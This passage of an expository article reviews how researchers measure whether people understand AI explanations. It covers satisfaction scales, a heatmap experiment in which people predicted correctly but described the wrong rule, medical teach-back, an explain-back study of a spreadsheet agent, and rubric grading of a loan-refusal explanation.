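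### What a satisfaction scale measures

The rating question for Ana's letter came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which people *feel* that they understand the system. People give a mark from 1 to 5 for their agreement with eight statements:

- From the explanation, they understand how the system works.
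- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells them how to use the system.
- It is useful to their goals.
- It shows them how accurate the system is.
- It lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which of nine draft statements belonged in the scale, and dropped one, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored higher, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The test was easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained false statements. It also didn't show whether people who gave high ratings understood more. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring people's mental models separately, and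 never proposed the scale as a test of comprehension.

Satisfaction can rise without comprehension because people can't easily judge what an explanation leaves out. If the lender replaced Ana's table with a friendly page about how carefully its software considers every application, she might rate the page as complete because she doesn't know that the software uses weights. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Averaging several rating items gives a steadier measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, five items adapted from the scale correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, far more closely than they did with prediction accuracy.

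Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a similar split between ratings and predictions with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Some participants read causal explanations (John was over the limit because he drank five units), and others read counterfactual ones (John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three). Participants then predicted the app's output for new drinkers, with no explanations shown. The counterfactual group reported more satisfaction and trust than the causal group but predicted no better.

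### Explanations with nothing in them

Empty, or "placebic", explanations look like reasons but tell the reader nothing new. The term goes back to a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested how readily people accept uninformative excuses. Placebic explanations are useful for testing a questionnaire because they should score low on a good measure of understanding.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the largest total payout. Participants were given each person's age, lifespan, marital status and basic benefit. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age after answering. One group of 63 saw nothing more. A second group also read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would bring this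 person the most in the long run. A third group read an "actionable" explanation, which people could use in later cases. For the same person, they read that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

Participants then did ten new cases without the AI, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy. The table shows their average error in years for each choice.

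| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the empty group, which did no better than people with no explanation. The actionable group also earned clearly larger bonuses than people with no explanation, but its errors were not quite significantly smaller than theirs (p = 0.07). It was still off by two and a half years on average, so the explanations taught people something but far from everything.

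The ratings did not reveal this. Satisfaction with the AI was equivalent in the two groups that received explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. That may be unsurprising, since the three satisfaction statements were mostly about enjoyment. But the groups also didn't differ significantly on three other statements about whether the explanations had given them insight. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to prefer an empty explanation to none, but found no significant difference between those two groups in satisfaction with the practice.

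Some ratings did follow performance. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and rated the explanations as more insightful (−0.32). The timing of the questionnaire weakens this evidence for ratings. Participants filled it in after the test, during which they saw their errors and bonuses, so those who did well had good reason to think that the practice had prepared them.

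Shymanski, Brue and Sen had seen a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). For one puzzle, the empty explanation was that the recommended move was the most advantageous, and the actionable one was that it forked the king and rook with a pawn, attacking both at once. Players given empty explanations had the highest average score in practice but the lowest in the test without the AI, a drop of 21%. Players given actionable explanations scored about the same in both, and did better in the test than those given empty ones, but not significantly better than those given none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The test scores cover only 70 of the 97 people who attempted the test, because the researchers removed attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

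### A study with ratings alone

Researchers still publish studies that measure only how well people think they understand. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps explaining AI predictions. Each person saw them once without any text and once with a text about them written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven displays, and an earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model gave similar results.

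This is good evidence that people feel they understand such charts better with a text beside them, but not that they actually do, because participants never had to answer a question with a right answer. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it, and they recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. They also found that trust rose most among people whose perceived understanding rose most, but an illusion of understanding could raise trust just as well.

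The design also leaves open whether the content of the text mattered, because Truss and colleagues compared a text with no text. An uninformative text of the same length might have raised the ratings too. The language model had instructions to mention accuracy improvements and to end on how the display helps users. Its text for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board included the fact that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This fact gives people a reason to trust the heatmap but doesn't help them read it. Perceived understanding rose more for this display than for any other.

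### The case for ratings and for stand-in tasks

Ratings directly measure people's attitudes, which matter in their own right. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, points out that ratings may measure an attitude, while performance scores may measure the behaviour it leads to. People may not read an explanation they dislike, even if it could teach them a lot. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI, and they want ratings to complement performance measures. But their own results make even that prediction uncertain, because if they are right that people skipped the ingredient lists, then people preferred the explanations they were less likely to use.

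*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the classic defence of stand-in tasks. Experiments with doctors making real diagnoses give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive. With a simplified task, researchers can recruit lay people, test many more of them, and control factors such as difficulty. This suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the simplified task must keep the essence of the real one, and they list how to achieve this as an open problem. Buçinca and colleagues concede that requiring realistic experiments for every new method could slow the field down.

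A stand-in task can therefore serve as a minimum requirement that is easy to run. If people can't work out what an AI will do when its explanation is all they have to think about, they are unlikely to manage it during a busy job. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes a filter that takes even less effort, in which an algorithm measures how much useful information an explanation contains before researchers recruit anyone. However, such filters can reject a good explanation. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the people who were best at changing a hotel-review classifier's output would have failed a prediction test.

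Real decisions are also an imperfect test of understanding. As with the house prices, people can correct an AI without knowing why it went wrong, and someone who understands the AI may be too hurried to check it. The decision task shows whether people use an explanation, while the prediction task comes closer to measuring whether they are able to use it.

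## The heatmap experiment: people who predicted correctly but described the wrong rule

People can predict a system's outputs well and still have the wrong idea of how it works. To see how often this happens, a tester has to know the system's real rule and ask the same people to predict outputs and describe the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and three colleagues did this with 200 people, who also rated their own understanding. The experiment mainly tested whether people understand a system less well when its explanations are less accurate.

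Researchers often judge an explanation by its fidelity or faithfulness, a computed score that estimates how closely the explanation matches what the model relied on. They tend to assume that a higher score means better understanding. With a real model, nobody can check the score against the true explanation. Baer and colleagues therefore invented a rule instead of using a model, made curves to fit it, and presented the results as an AI's decisions.

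### Curves with a hidden bump

Each curve had 200 points. Most of its shape came from a random walk, a line that moves up or down by chance at every step. The researchers added a peak or valley 30 points long at a random place. A peak made the curve Class A, and a valley made it Class B.

The random walk produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the curve alone gave little hint of which one decided its class. Prior knowledge didn't help either, because the curves represented nothing and their axes had no labels.

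A heatmap laid over the curve showed which stretch mattered. The position of the highlighting didn't reveal the answer, since peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere. Participants had to look at the highlighted stretch and work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

Each of four groups saw heatmaps of a different accuracy. For the 100% group, the highlight lay over the added bump, with some noise to make it look like the output of a real method. For the other groups, the researchers slid the highlight left or right so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the bump. Even at 55%, the highlight moved only about 14 of the curve's 200 points, and the colours and general appearance stayed the same.

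Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's decision after each prediction. They then predicted its decisions for 20 new curves, with heatmaps but without feedback. Each phase had equal numbers of curves from the two classes, so chance accuracy was 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

### Fewer good predictors

| Heatmap accuracy | People | Average score | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
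|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Hardly anyone in the 100% group scored near the group's average. Twenty-three of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many of the others scored near chance. If the 23 averaged 90%, the other 28 would have averaged about 52%. Luck can't explain the high scores, because a person guessing on 20 curves would get 16 or more right only about six times in a thousand.

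In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 curves right. Guessing alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points, not far below the standard deviation in these groups. Poor heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. But some people who saw accurate heatmaps also failed to learn, even though everyone had passed a check that they understood the task.

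The researchers ran two statistical tests on each pair of groups they compared. They used the first to check whether people with less accurate heatmaps predicted worse. If that test found no difference, the groups might be alike, or the study might be too small to tell them apart. They therefore used the second to check whether the data could rule out a loss of 0.10 or more (10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves).

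| Change in heatmap accuracy | Loss in points | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Worse |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Worse |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Worse |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | Loss of 10 points ruled out |

Only the effect of the step from 100% to 85% remains unclear. It could be anything from a small gain to a loss of almost 15 points, although the researchers chose group sizes to detect drops of about 9. The three significant losses would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons, which the researchers did not apply.

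Baer and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. The last row is weak evidence for this. The 70% group was only 4.4 points above chance, so a 10-point drop was unlikely because it would have put the group below chance. The comparison shows only that both groups were close to guessing.

Such a small shift did a surprising amount of harm. This may be because a highlight shifted to the right of a peak mostly covers the downward slope, and one shifted to the left mostly covers the upward slope. Valleys have the same two slopes, so someone who looks only at the highlighted stretch sees a slope that could belong to either class. Since no group worked without a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether poor heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

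### What earlier heatmap studies could not isolate

Earlier studies had cast doubt on whether computed scores predict how much people learn. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), the study with the huskies, leaves and foxes, found that fidelity scores did not track how well heatmaps helped people predict a model. Kares, Speith and colleagues (*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, 2025) gave 166 people one of three kinds of heatmap and had them estimate how accurate an image classifier was. Grad-CAM, which colours whole regions, helped people most. Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces edges, did best on the computed scores, and the researchers had predicted that it would also help people most. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three kinds.

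These methods differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so people may have found Grad-CAM easier to read regardless of how accurate it was. Sliding one kind of highlight along a curve removes that problem, but it tests only one kind of error. Real heatmaps can also be noisy or biased in a consistent direction, and those errors might have quite different effects.

The invented AI was also always right, so a heatmap that accurately showed what the AI used also showed what mattered for the task. A real model can rely on the wrong feature, as with the wolves and the snow, and an accurate heatmap then shows people a bad reason. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice.

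### How well people thought they understood

In the 100% group, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, which had the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed, even though the group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

Ratings and prediction scores correlated weakly on average (0.24 or less). They were related only when heatmaps were fully accurate, and then mainly among people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues suggest that explanation quality may partly determine whether ratings match performance.

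Guessing is another, simpler reason for the weak correlations at the lower levels. In the 55% group, guessing alone would produce about four-fifths of the variance in scores, and ratings can't be expected to track luck. The average correlation therefore makes ratings look somewhat worse than they are. They are still a poor measure of understanding, though, because the 37% who agreed that they understood are a problem whatever the correlation.

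The wording of a rating also matters. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people's errors were related to their satisfaction with the practice but almost unrelated to their satisfaction with the AI (correlation −0.07). *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify a game-playing AI's goal. More confident people were more accurate with one kind of explanation but less accurate with another. People rated the two kinds about equally easy to understand, even though accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points.

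### Right predictions, wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully accurate heatmaps, only 12 named peaks and valleys as the pattern the AI used. Nine named something else, and two gave no rule. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend, its variability and the position of the highlight. A researcher using only the prediction test would have concluded that almost half of the group understood the AI, compared with 14 of 51 (27%) if they had only asked for the rule.

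Some people also named the right rule but predicted poorly. In the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly. A person may know that peaks mean A and still misread a curve when the highlight is slightly off or the random walk obscures the bump. A few of the 17 may also have named the rule by luck, since peaks and valleys are an obvious thing to mention about a curve. But only six of the 98 people in the two worst groups mentioned them, so luck probably accounts for about three of the 17.

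The nine may have acquired a skill without a correct picture of the rule, perhaps by learning which shapes under the highlight went with which class. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but not at answering questions about it. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people sorted strings of letters by a hidden grammar. They were right 65% of the time even when they said they were guessing, although that figure seems to come from only ten people.

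Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but larger experiment in *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*. They had 152 students sort short bursts of clicking noise into two categories, with feedback after each of 170 attempts. Each student did this three times with different rules and wrote down the rule after each round. The researchers counted a rule as learned if the student reached 70% correct.

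| What decided the category | Learned to sort | Stated the rule | Learned but could not state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 97% | 89% | 9% |
| Regularity of the rhythm | 41% | 29% | 21% |
| Whether more clicks came early or late | 12% | 5% | 11% |

About half of the people who learned to sort the sounds by the rhythm rule could not say how they did it, which is close to the 11 of 23 in the heatmap experiment. With the hardest rule, nearly everyone who learned to sort could not say how. This suggests that the two tests most often give different results when a rule is difficult to learn.

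However, people who learn to use a rule can sometimes describe it too. In *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition*, people played a video game in which the height of a demon's horns showed which way it would run. Players who could state this rule after the game had learned to exploit it, while the others showed no sign of having learned it. The nine people who predicted well but described the wrong rule therefore need a separate explanation.

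Some of them may have believed a false rule that happened to work. For example, someone might think the AI checks whether the curve is rising where the highlight begins. When the highlight fits the bump exactly, the curve rises at that point if the bump is a peak and falls if it is a valley, so this person will mostly predict correctly, even though the answer "it looks at the trend" counts as wrong.

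In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) raise a similar objection to an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. Shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the one on the far right, but denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks argue that position may have correlated with the shoppers' choices without being the basis for them. If so, the shoppers weren't wrong about their reasons, and the experimenters were asking about the wrong thing. Similarly, people in the heatmap experiment may have accurately reported the rule they used, even though it wasn't the AI's.

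Baer and colleagues also caution that an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words, but people seem more likely to have misunderstood the question than to have lacked the words. "Hills are A and dips are B" would have been enough, and 31 people in the 100% and 85% groups gave an acceptable answer. The hardest rule for the clicking sounds was also easy to state once a person had thought of it. About one person in nine across the four groups described only the heatmap, writing, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". That is true, but it leaves out the pattern the AI was detecting there.

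The two coders could also have marked some answers wrongly. They initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 answers and settled each one together. At that rate, they would have disagreed on about three of the 23 good predictors' answers, too few to account for nine wrong rules. But their agreement shows only that they applied the same standard, and both could have marked down a clumsy answer from someone who had the right idea.

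### Telling the explanations apart

Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that a gap between what people do and what they report is convincing only if the measure of their reports is reliable, sensitive, relevant, and taken soon enough after the behaviour. In the heatmap experiment, participants got one open question about the rule, after all 20 test curves. Baer and colleagues recommend interviews or having people think aloud as they predict, though the meal experiments suggest that thinking aloud may change how people use an explanation.

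Asking people to sketch a curve that the AI would put in Class A would be a good test of whether they understood the rule but couldn't put it into words. Someone who draws a hump under the highlight has the right idea, whatever they wrote. It would be even easier to check whether the marking was too strict, because the researchers have published the data and another team could rescore the answers by a more generous standard.

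To find out whether people were following a false rule, the tester needs curves for which that rule and the real one give different predictions. If someone believes the rule depends on a rising start, the tester could begin the highlight just past a peak, where the curve is falling. The person was using the rule they described if they predict Class B, but they know more about the AI than their description suggests if they predict Class A.

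## Explaining it back: from medical teach-back to a spreadsheet agent

Explaining something, as an explain-back test requires, often changes how well people think they understand it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote explanations of four of them, showing how each step caused the next. After that, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding one last time.

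People rated their understanding of something higher before explaining it than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, reports that Rozenblit and Keil found people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

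One likely cause is that people mistake familiarity with the parts for knowledge of how they work together. Someone who can name the three factors in Ana's loan letter may feel that they know how the lender's software decides. People may also confuse knowing how to use something with understanding how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

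### The same drop with an AI's explanations

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had studied explanations of a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading on facts that raised the predicted risk and blue on facts that lowered it. They could also load more requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

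Participants then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves in general, predicted its output in eight questions, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which facts matter most and 7 meant also knowing how the facts interact. Forty people, mostly students, did this on a video call with a researcher. Another 107 did it alone online, after studying the predictions without explanations.

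| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation led 48% of the supervised group to lower their ratings, but only 25% of the online group, whose average drop was not significant. Most of the online group lowered their ratings only after seeing their results. Both groups did poorly, with the supervised group averaging 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

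Chromik and colleagues think that writing exposes the illusion only if people put effort into it. The supervised group did spend longer writing, an average of 10.9 minutes against 6.7. But the groups also differed in how the researchers recruited them and in whether anyone was watching, so the study can't isolate the effect of effort. It also had no group that rated itself twice without writing anything in between.

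A drop in a rating is also a poor measure of what someone failed to understand. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis, cites evidence that explaining one thing may make people less sure that they understand unrelated things. If explaining a zip also makes someone doubt their understanding of how snow forms, part of the drop in their rating for the zip is general modesty. To find out what makes people notice gaps in their knowledge, researchers have to examine the explanations themselves. In an experiment that Marsh helped to run, people rated how complete and accurate their own explanations were, and the researchers coded the explanations for causal complexity. Chromik and colleagues did not score what their participants wrote, so they can't tell whether the people who became less confident had written the worst explanations.

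### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses use explain-back to check that patients have understood their instructions. They call it teach-back, and it usually goes like this:

1. The nurse explains one or two points in plain language, for example how to take an antibiotic.
2. She asks the patient to explain them in his own words, and says that she is checking how clearly she explained, so that he doesn't feel he is sitting an exam.
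3. If he leaves something out or gets it wrong, she explains that point again in a different way.
4. She asks him again, and repeats the cycle until he gets it right.

The patient can pass by repeating what he has just heard. A better question is what he will do if he feels well on the third day. To work out that he should still finish the course, he has to apply the instruction to a situation the nurse may not have mentioned.

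In ordinary practice, doctors seem to have rarely checked whether patients understood them. In *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues studied recorded visits by diabetic patients with low health literacy. The doctors checked recall or comprehension of only about one in eight new concepts. Patients whose doctors checked tended to have better control of their blood sugar, but this may be because those doctors were more careful in other ways too.

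Randomised trials deal with that problem. Griffey and colleagues published one in 2015 with emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Patients who received teach-back understood their instructions about medicines, self-care and follow-up better than those given standard instructions. They were no more satisfied, though, and did not rate their own comprehension higher, so a questionnaire about perceived understanding would not have detected the benefit.

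A 2016 review by Ha Dinh and colleagues covered 12 studies of teach-back for people with chronic diseases. Four studies found that patients knew more about their disease, and five found fewer hospital admissions, though these reductions were not always statistically significant.

These studies show that teach-back works as teaching. It has a problem as a test, because the nurse repeats it until the patient succeeds, so everyone who finishes has the same score. To measure understanding, researchers should score the first attempt, before any correction, and record how many rounds each person needed. If 70% of readers can correctly describe an AI system at the first attempt after one explanation, and only 40% can after another, that difference is useful evidence about the explanations even if everyone succeeds by the third attempt.

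### What the spreadsheet agent did and why

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) used explain-back to compare two versions of an AI agent for Microsoft Excel. An agent carries out a multi-step task by itself. Their version, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains the step, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user ask questions or request a change. The comparison version made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary.

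The 16 participants were 12 graduate students and four financial analysts. Each did one task with each version. One task was to fill in a price column using a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour the cells. The other was to weight revenues by probabilities from a second sheet, total them by priority and remove duplicates. After each task, participants responded aloud to the prompt "explain what the agent did and why".

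The researchers divided each answer into segments and looked for five things:

- **Procedure:** a step the agent took, or its outcome.
- **Mechanism:** why a change happened.
- **Formula:** a particular formula or piece of logic.
- **Error:** where the agent went wrong.
- **Specifics:** a particular column, cell or value.

Each person's score for depth of understanding was the number of coded segments. It averaged 4.38 with PISTA and 2.94 with the comparison version, a significant difference (p = 0.015). People completed about half of the requirements with either version (53% and 50%).

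Sabouri and colleagues call the count an objective measure of depth. But none of the five codes records whether a statement is true, so the count isn't evidence that a person's account was right. Someone who says the agent took the probabilities from the wrong sheet, when it used the right one, earns credit for describing an error. The count does show how much people said about the agent's work and what kinds of things they mentioned, which is useful because a person who can't mention any formulas is in a poor position to check them.

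PISTA also named formulas and described each step on the screen, so participants had more to repeat and could score higher just by recalling the display. Only ten of the 16 used its step explanations, so the gain may have come as much from watching the work in stages as from reading about it.

People may also score high because they already know how to do the task. Several participants said that PISTA's steps matched how they would have done it. Such a person could describe their own method and sound as if they had understood the agent's. Prediction tests have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The tester should include a step where the agent did something unusual but valid, and see whether people describe what it did or what they would have done.

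A small change to the scoring would also help. A coder could compare each segment with a record of the agent's actions and mark it true or false. An answer with five true segments would then no longer get the same score as one with three true and two false.

### A rubric for Ana's refusal

A rubric is a list of what an answer must contain to earn each point. *Applying math onto mechanisms*, a study that used a toy robot, offers a good model. Participants explained how the robot moves and drew a diagram. To count as knowing the mechanism, they had to mention both the motors and the wheels and show that the turning motors made the wheels turn.

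The same idea works for the refused loan, where the prompt was to tell Ana why the software refused her and what would have changed the outcome. The grader awards one point for each element:

| Element | Earns the point | Does not earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Her low mark for debt kept her below the pass mark | A list of her marks, or only her total |
| Link | The low mark did so much harm because debt counts most | A mention of the weights that isn't connected to the refusal |
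| Change | A change that gets her to 6 under the real rule | "A better score", or a change that leaves her below 6 |

An answer that raises her debt mark from 3 to 5 earns the third point because it takes her total to 6.3. An answer that raises only her income mark to 10 doesn't earn it, because her total would be 5.9. The grader records any false statements about the software separately from the points.

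Here are three invented answers:

**Answer A.** "Ana got 1.5 points for debt, 2.4 for income and 1.4 for her time in the job. That comes to 5.3, which is less than 6, so she was turned down. She needed a higher total."

**Answer B.** "The software weighs three aspects of an application and combines them into an overall score. Debt carries half the weight, but Ana was rejected because of her income, which earned only 2.4 of a possible 3 points. She would have been approved with a higher salary."

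**Answer C.** "its the debt, she only got 3 and that one counts more than the others so it drags the whole thing down. if she paid some off and got like a 5 shed be ok"

| Answer | Cause | Link | Change | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| B, fluent but wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low income caused the refusal, and a higher salary alone would have been enough |
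| C, clumsy but right | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Answer A would do well on a recall test because everything in it comes from the letter. It scores zero here because it doesn't identify what made the difference. Its writer may understand the decision and have thought the figures were enough. A follow-up question, such as which of the three marks Ana should work on, would settle this, as long as everyone is asked the same one.

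Answer B also scores zero, this time because its writer believes a false rule. A single total would hide that difference. A count like the one in the spreadsheet study would even give Answer B credit, because it describes a procedure, mentions a weight, gives a specific figure and offers a reason. Answer C gives a reason and two figures but leaves out how the software combines the marks.

The rubric's strictness depends on what the explanation is for. A customer who knows only that her debts were the problem has learned something useful, so she gets one point out of three. An auditor of the software should probably need all three points. The tester should decide how strict to be before reading any answers, because it is easy to relax a rule for an answer that sounds intelligent.

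The letter should be out of sight, as in a prediction test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

### When graders disagree

Two people should grade at least a sample of the answers separately, without knowing which explanation each participant saw. The share of answers on which they agree can look better than it is, because graders who pass nearly everyone will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

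κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. If each had passed 80% of answers at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, a modest result halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Sabouri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91, but it comes from an earlier study of theirs, in which they coded interviews and recorded behaviour from eight people. They don't report how often raters disagreed about the explanations, only that the raters settled disagreements by discussion. Discussion gives each answer one agreed score, but it doesn't show whether another pair of raters would have reached the same score. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the explanations were correct, since two raters can agree perfectly on how many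 formulas a person mentioned without checking whether the agent used them.

### Writing skill and machine graders

Answer C would lose marks with a grader who is impressed by good prose, and even a fair grader can't credit an idea that the writer failed to express. These problems matter most when comparing different people, such as experts with lay people, or native speakers with non-native speakers.

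The robot study reduced the problem by accepting a correct answer in either words or a drawing. The spreadsheet study had each person explain both versions of the agent, so a talkative participant could raise both averages but not create the difference between them. If each person sees only one explanation, the tester could first have everyone explain something familiar, such as how to withdraw cash from a machine, and adjust the results for that score.

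A language model can grade far more answers than people can, without tiring. But like people, it may grade fluent answers too generously, and its background knowledge can also affect its grades. Low income is a common reason for refusing a loan, so a model might accept Answer B as plausible unless its instructions include the lender's rule and Ana's marks. It might also give a vague answer too much credit by filling in what the writer should have meant. Model judges did not always match people in the prediction studies either.

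Anyone who uses a machine grader should therefore have people grade a random sample too, and measure how well the people and the machine agree, separately for polished and clumsy answers. Prepared answers like the three above make a quick first check. If the model gives B more points than C, it isn't ready to grade other answers.

Participants can also use language models to write their explanations. Chromik and colleagues excluded one online participant whose explanation had probably come from a bot. They could tell because the text was poor, but a current model would write a good explanation. A spoken answer with an unexpected follow-up question is harder to fake.

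### What explaining does to understanding

Explaining something may improve a person's understanding of it. The spreadsheet codebook draws on work by Michelene Chi and colleagues, who reported in 1994 that prompting people to explain material to themselves improved their understanding. Teach-back relies partly on the same effect. Mueller and colleagues warn that experiments on explainable AI can produce this effect unintentionally, because the procedures push people to work out an explanation.

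In the loan-default study, everyone wrote an explanation before taking the prediction test, so their scores include anything they learned by writing it. In the supervised group, 85% agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding of the AI, as did 69% of the online group. One participant compared it to a feedback loop that exposed his misconceptions. Someone who only reads an explanation at work doesn't get this help, and may understand less than the participants did.

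Mueller and colleagues see promise in having people predict the AI's outputs and interviewing them after the experiment. Because the interview comes last, explaining can't improve the predictions, though making predictions may improve the explanations. To measure the effect of explaining, the tester can have a randomly chosen half of the participants write their explanation before the prediction test and the other half afterwards. If the first half predict better, the difference shows how much they learned from writing.

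## Comprehension questions about credit decisions and mathematical proofs

Written questions with fixed answers avoid most of the disagreement between graders that affects explain-back, but simple ones test only recall. A tester can make them harder by asking about something the explanation leaves open. Suppose the lender sends Ana a shorter letter that omits the weights and lists only the points she gained or lost on each factor compared with an applicant who would just pass. The tester asks whether a higher mark for time in the job would raise her total. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from this letter, because it shows only what her present mark contributed. Someone who answers "yes" may well be right about the software, but they couldn't have learned that from the letter.

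### Stated and unstated information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, put questions of this kind to 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read about models that use health measurements to predict whether someone is at high risk of a disease. Each person saw four explanations:

- a ranking of how much each measurement counts for the model overall
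- a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual, giving the smallest change that would alter one patient's prediction
- the whole model, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could determine whether only one of the statements was true or false from the explanation. For example, the ranking showed that glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

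| Explanation | Right on the stated part | Right on the open part |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so for three of the explanations people did worse than guessing on the statements that the explanation left open. People chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the open statements, where it was correct, and for roughly 19% of the statements that the explanation settled, where it was wrong.

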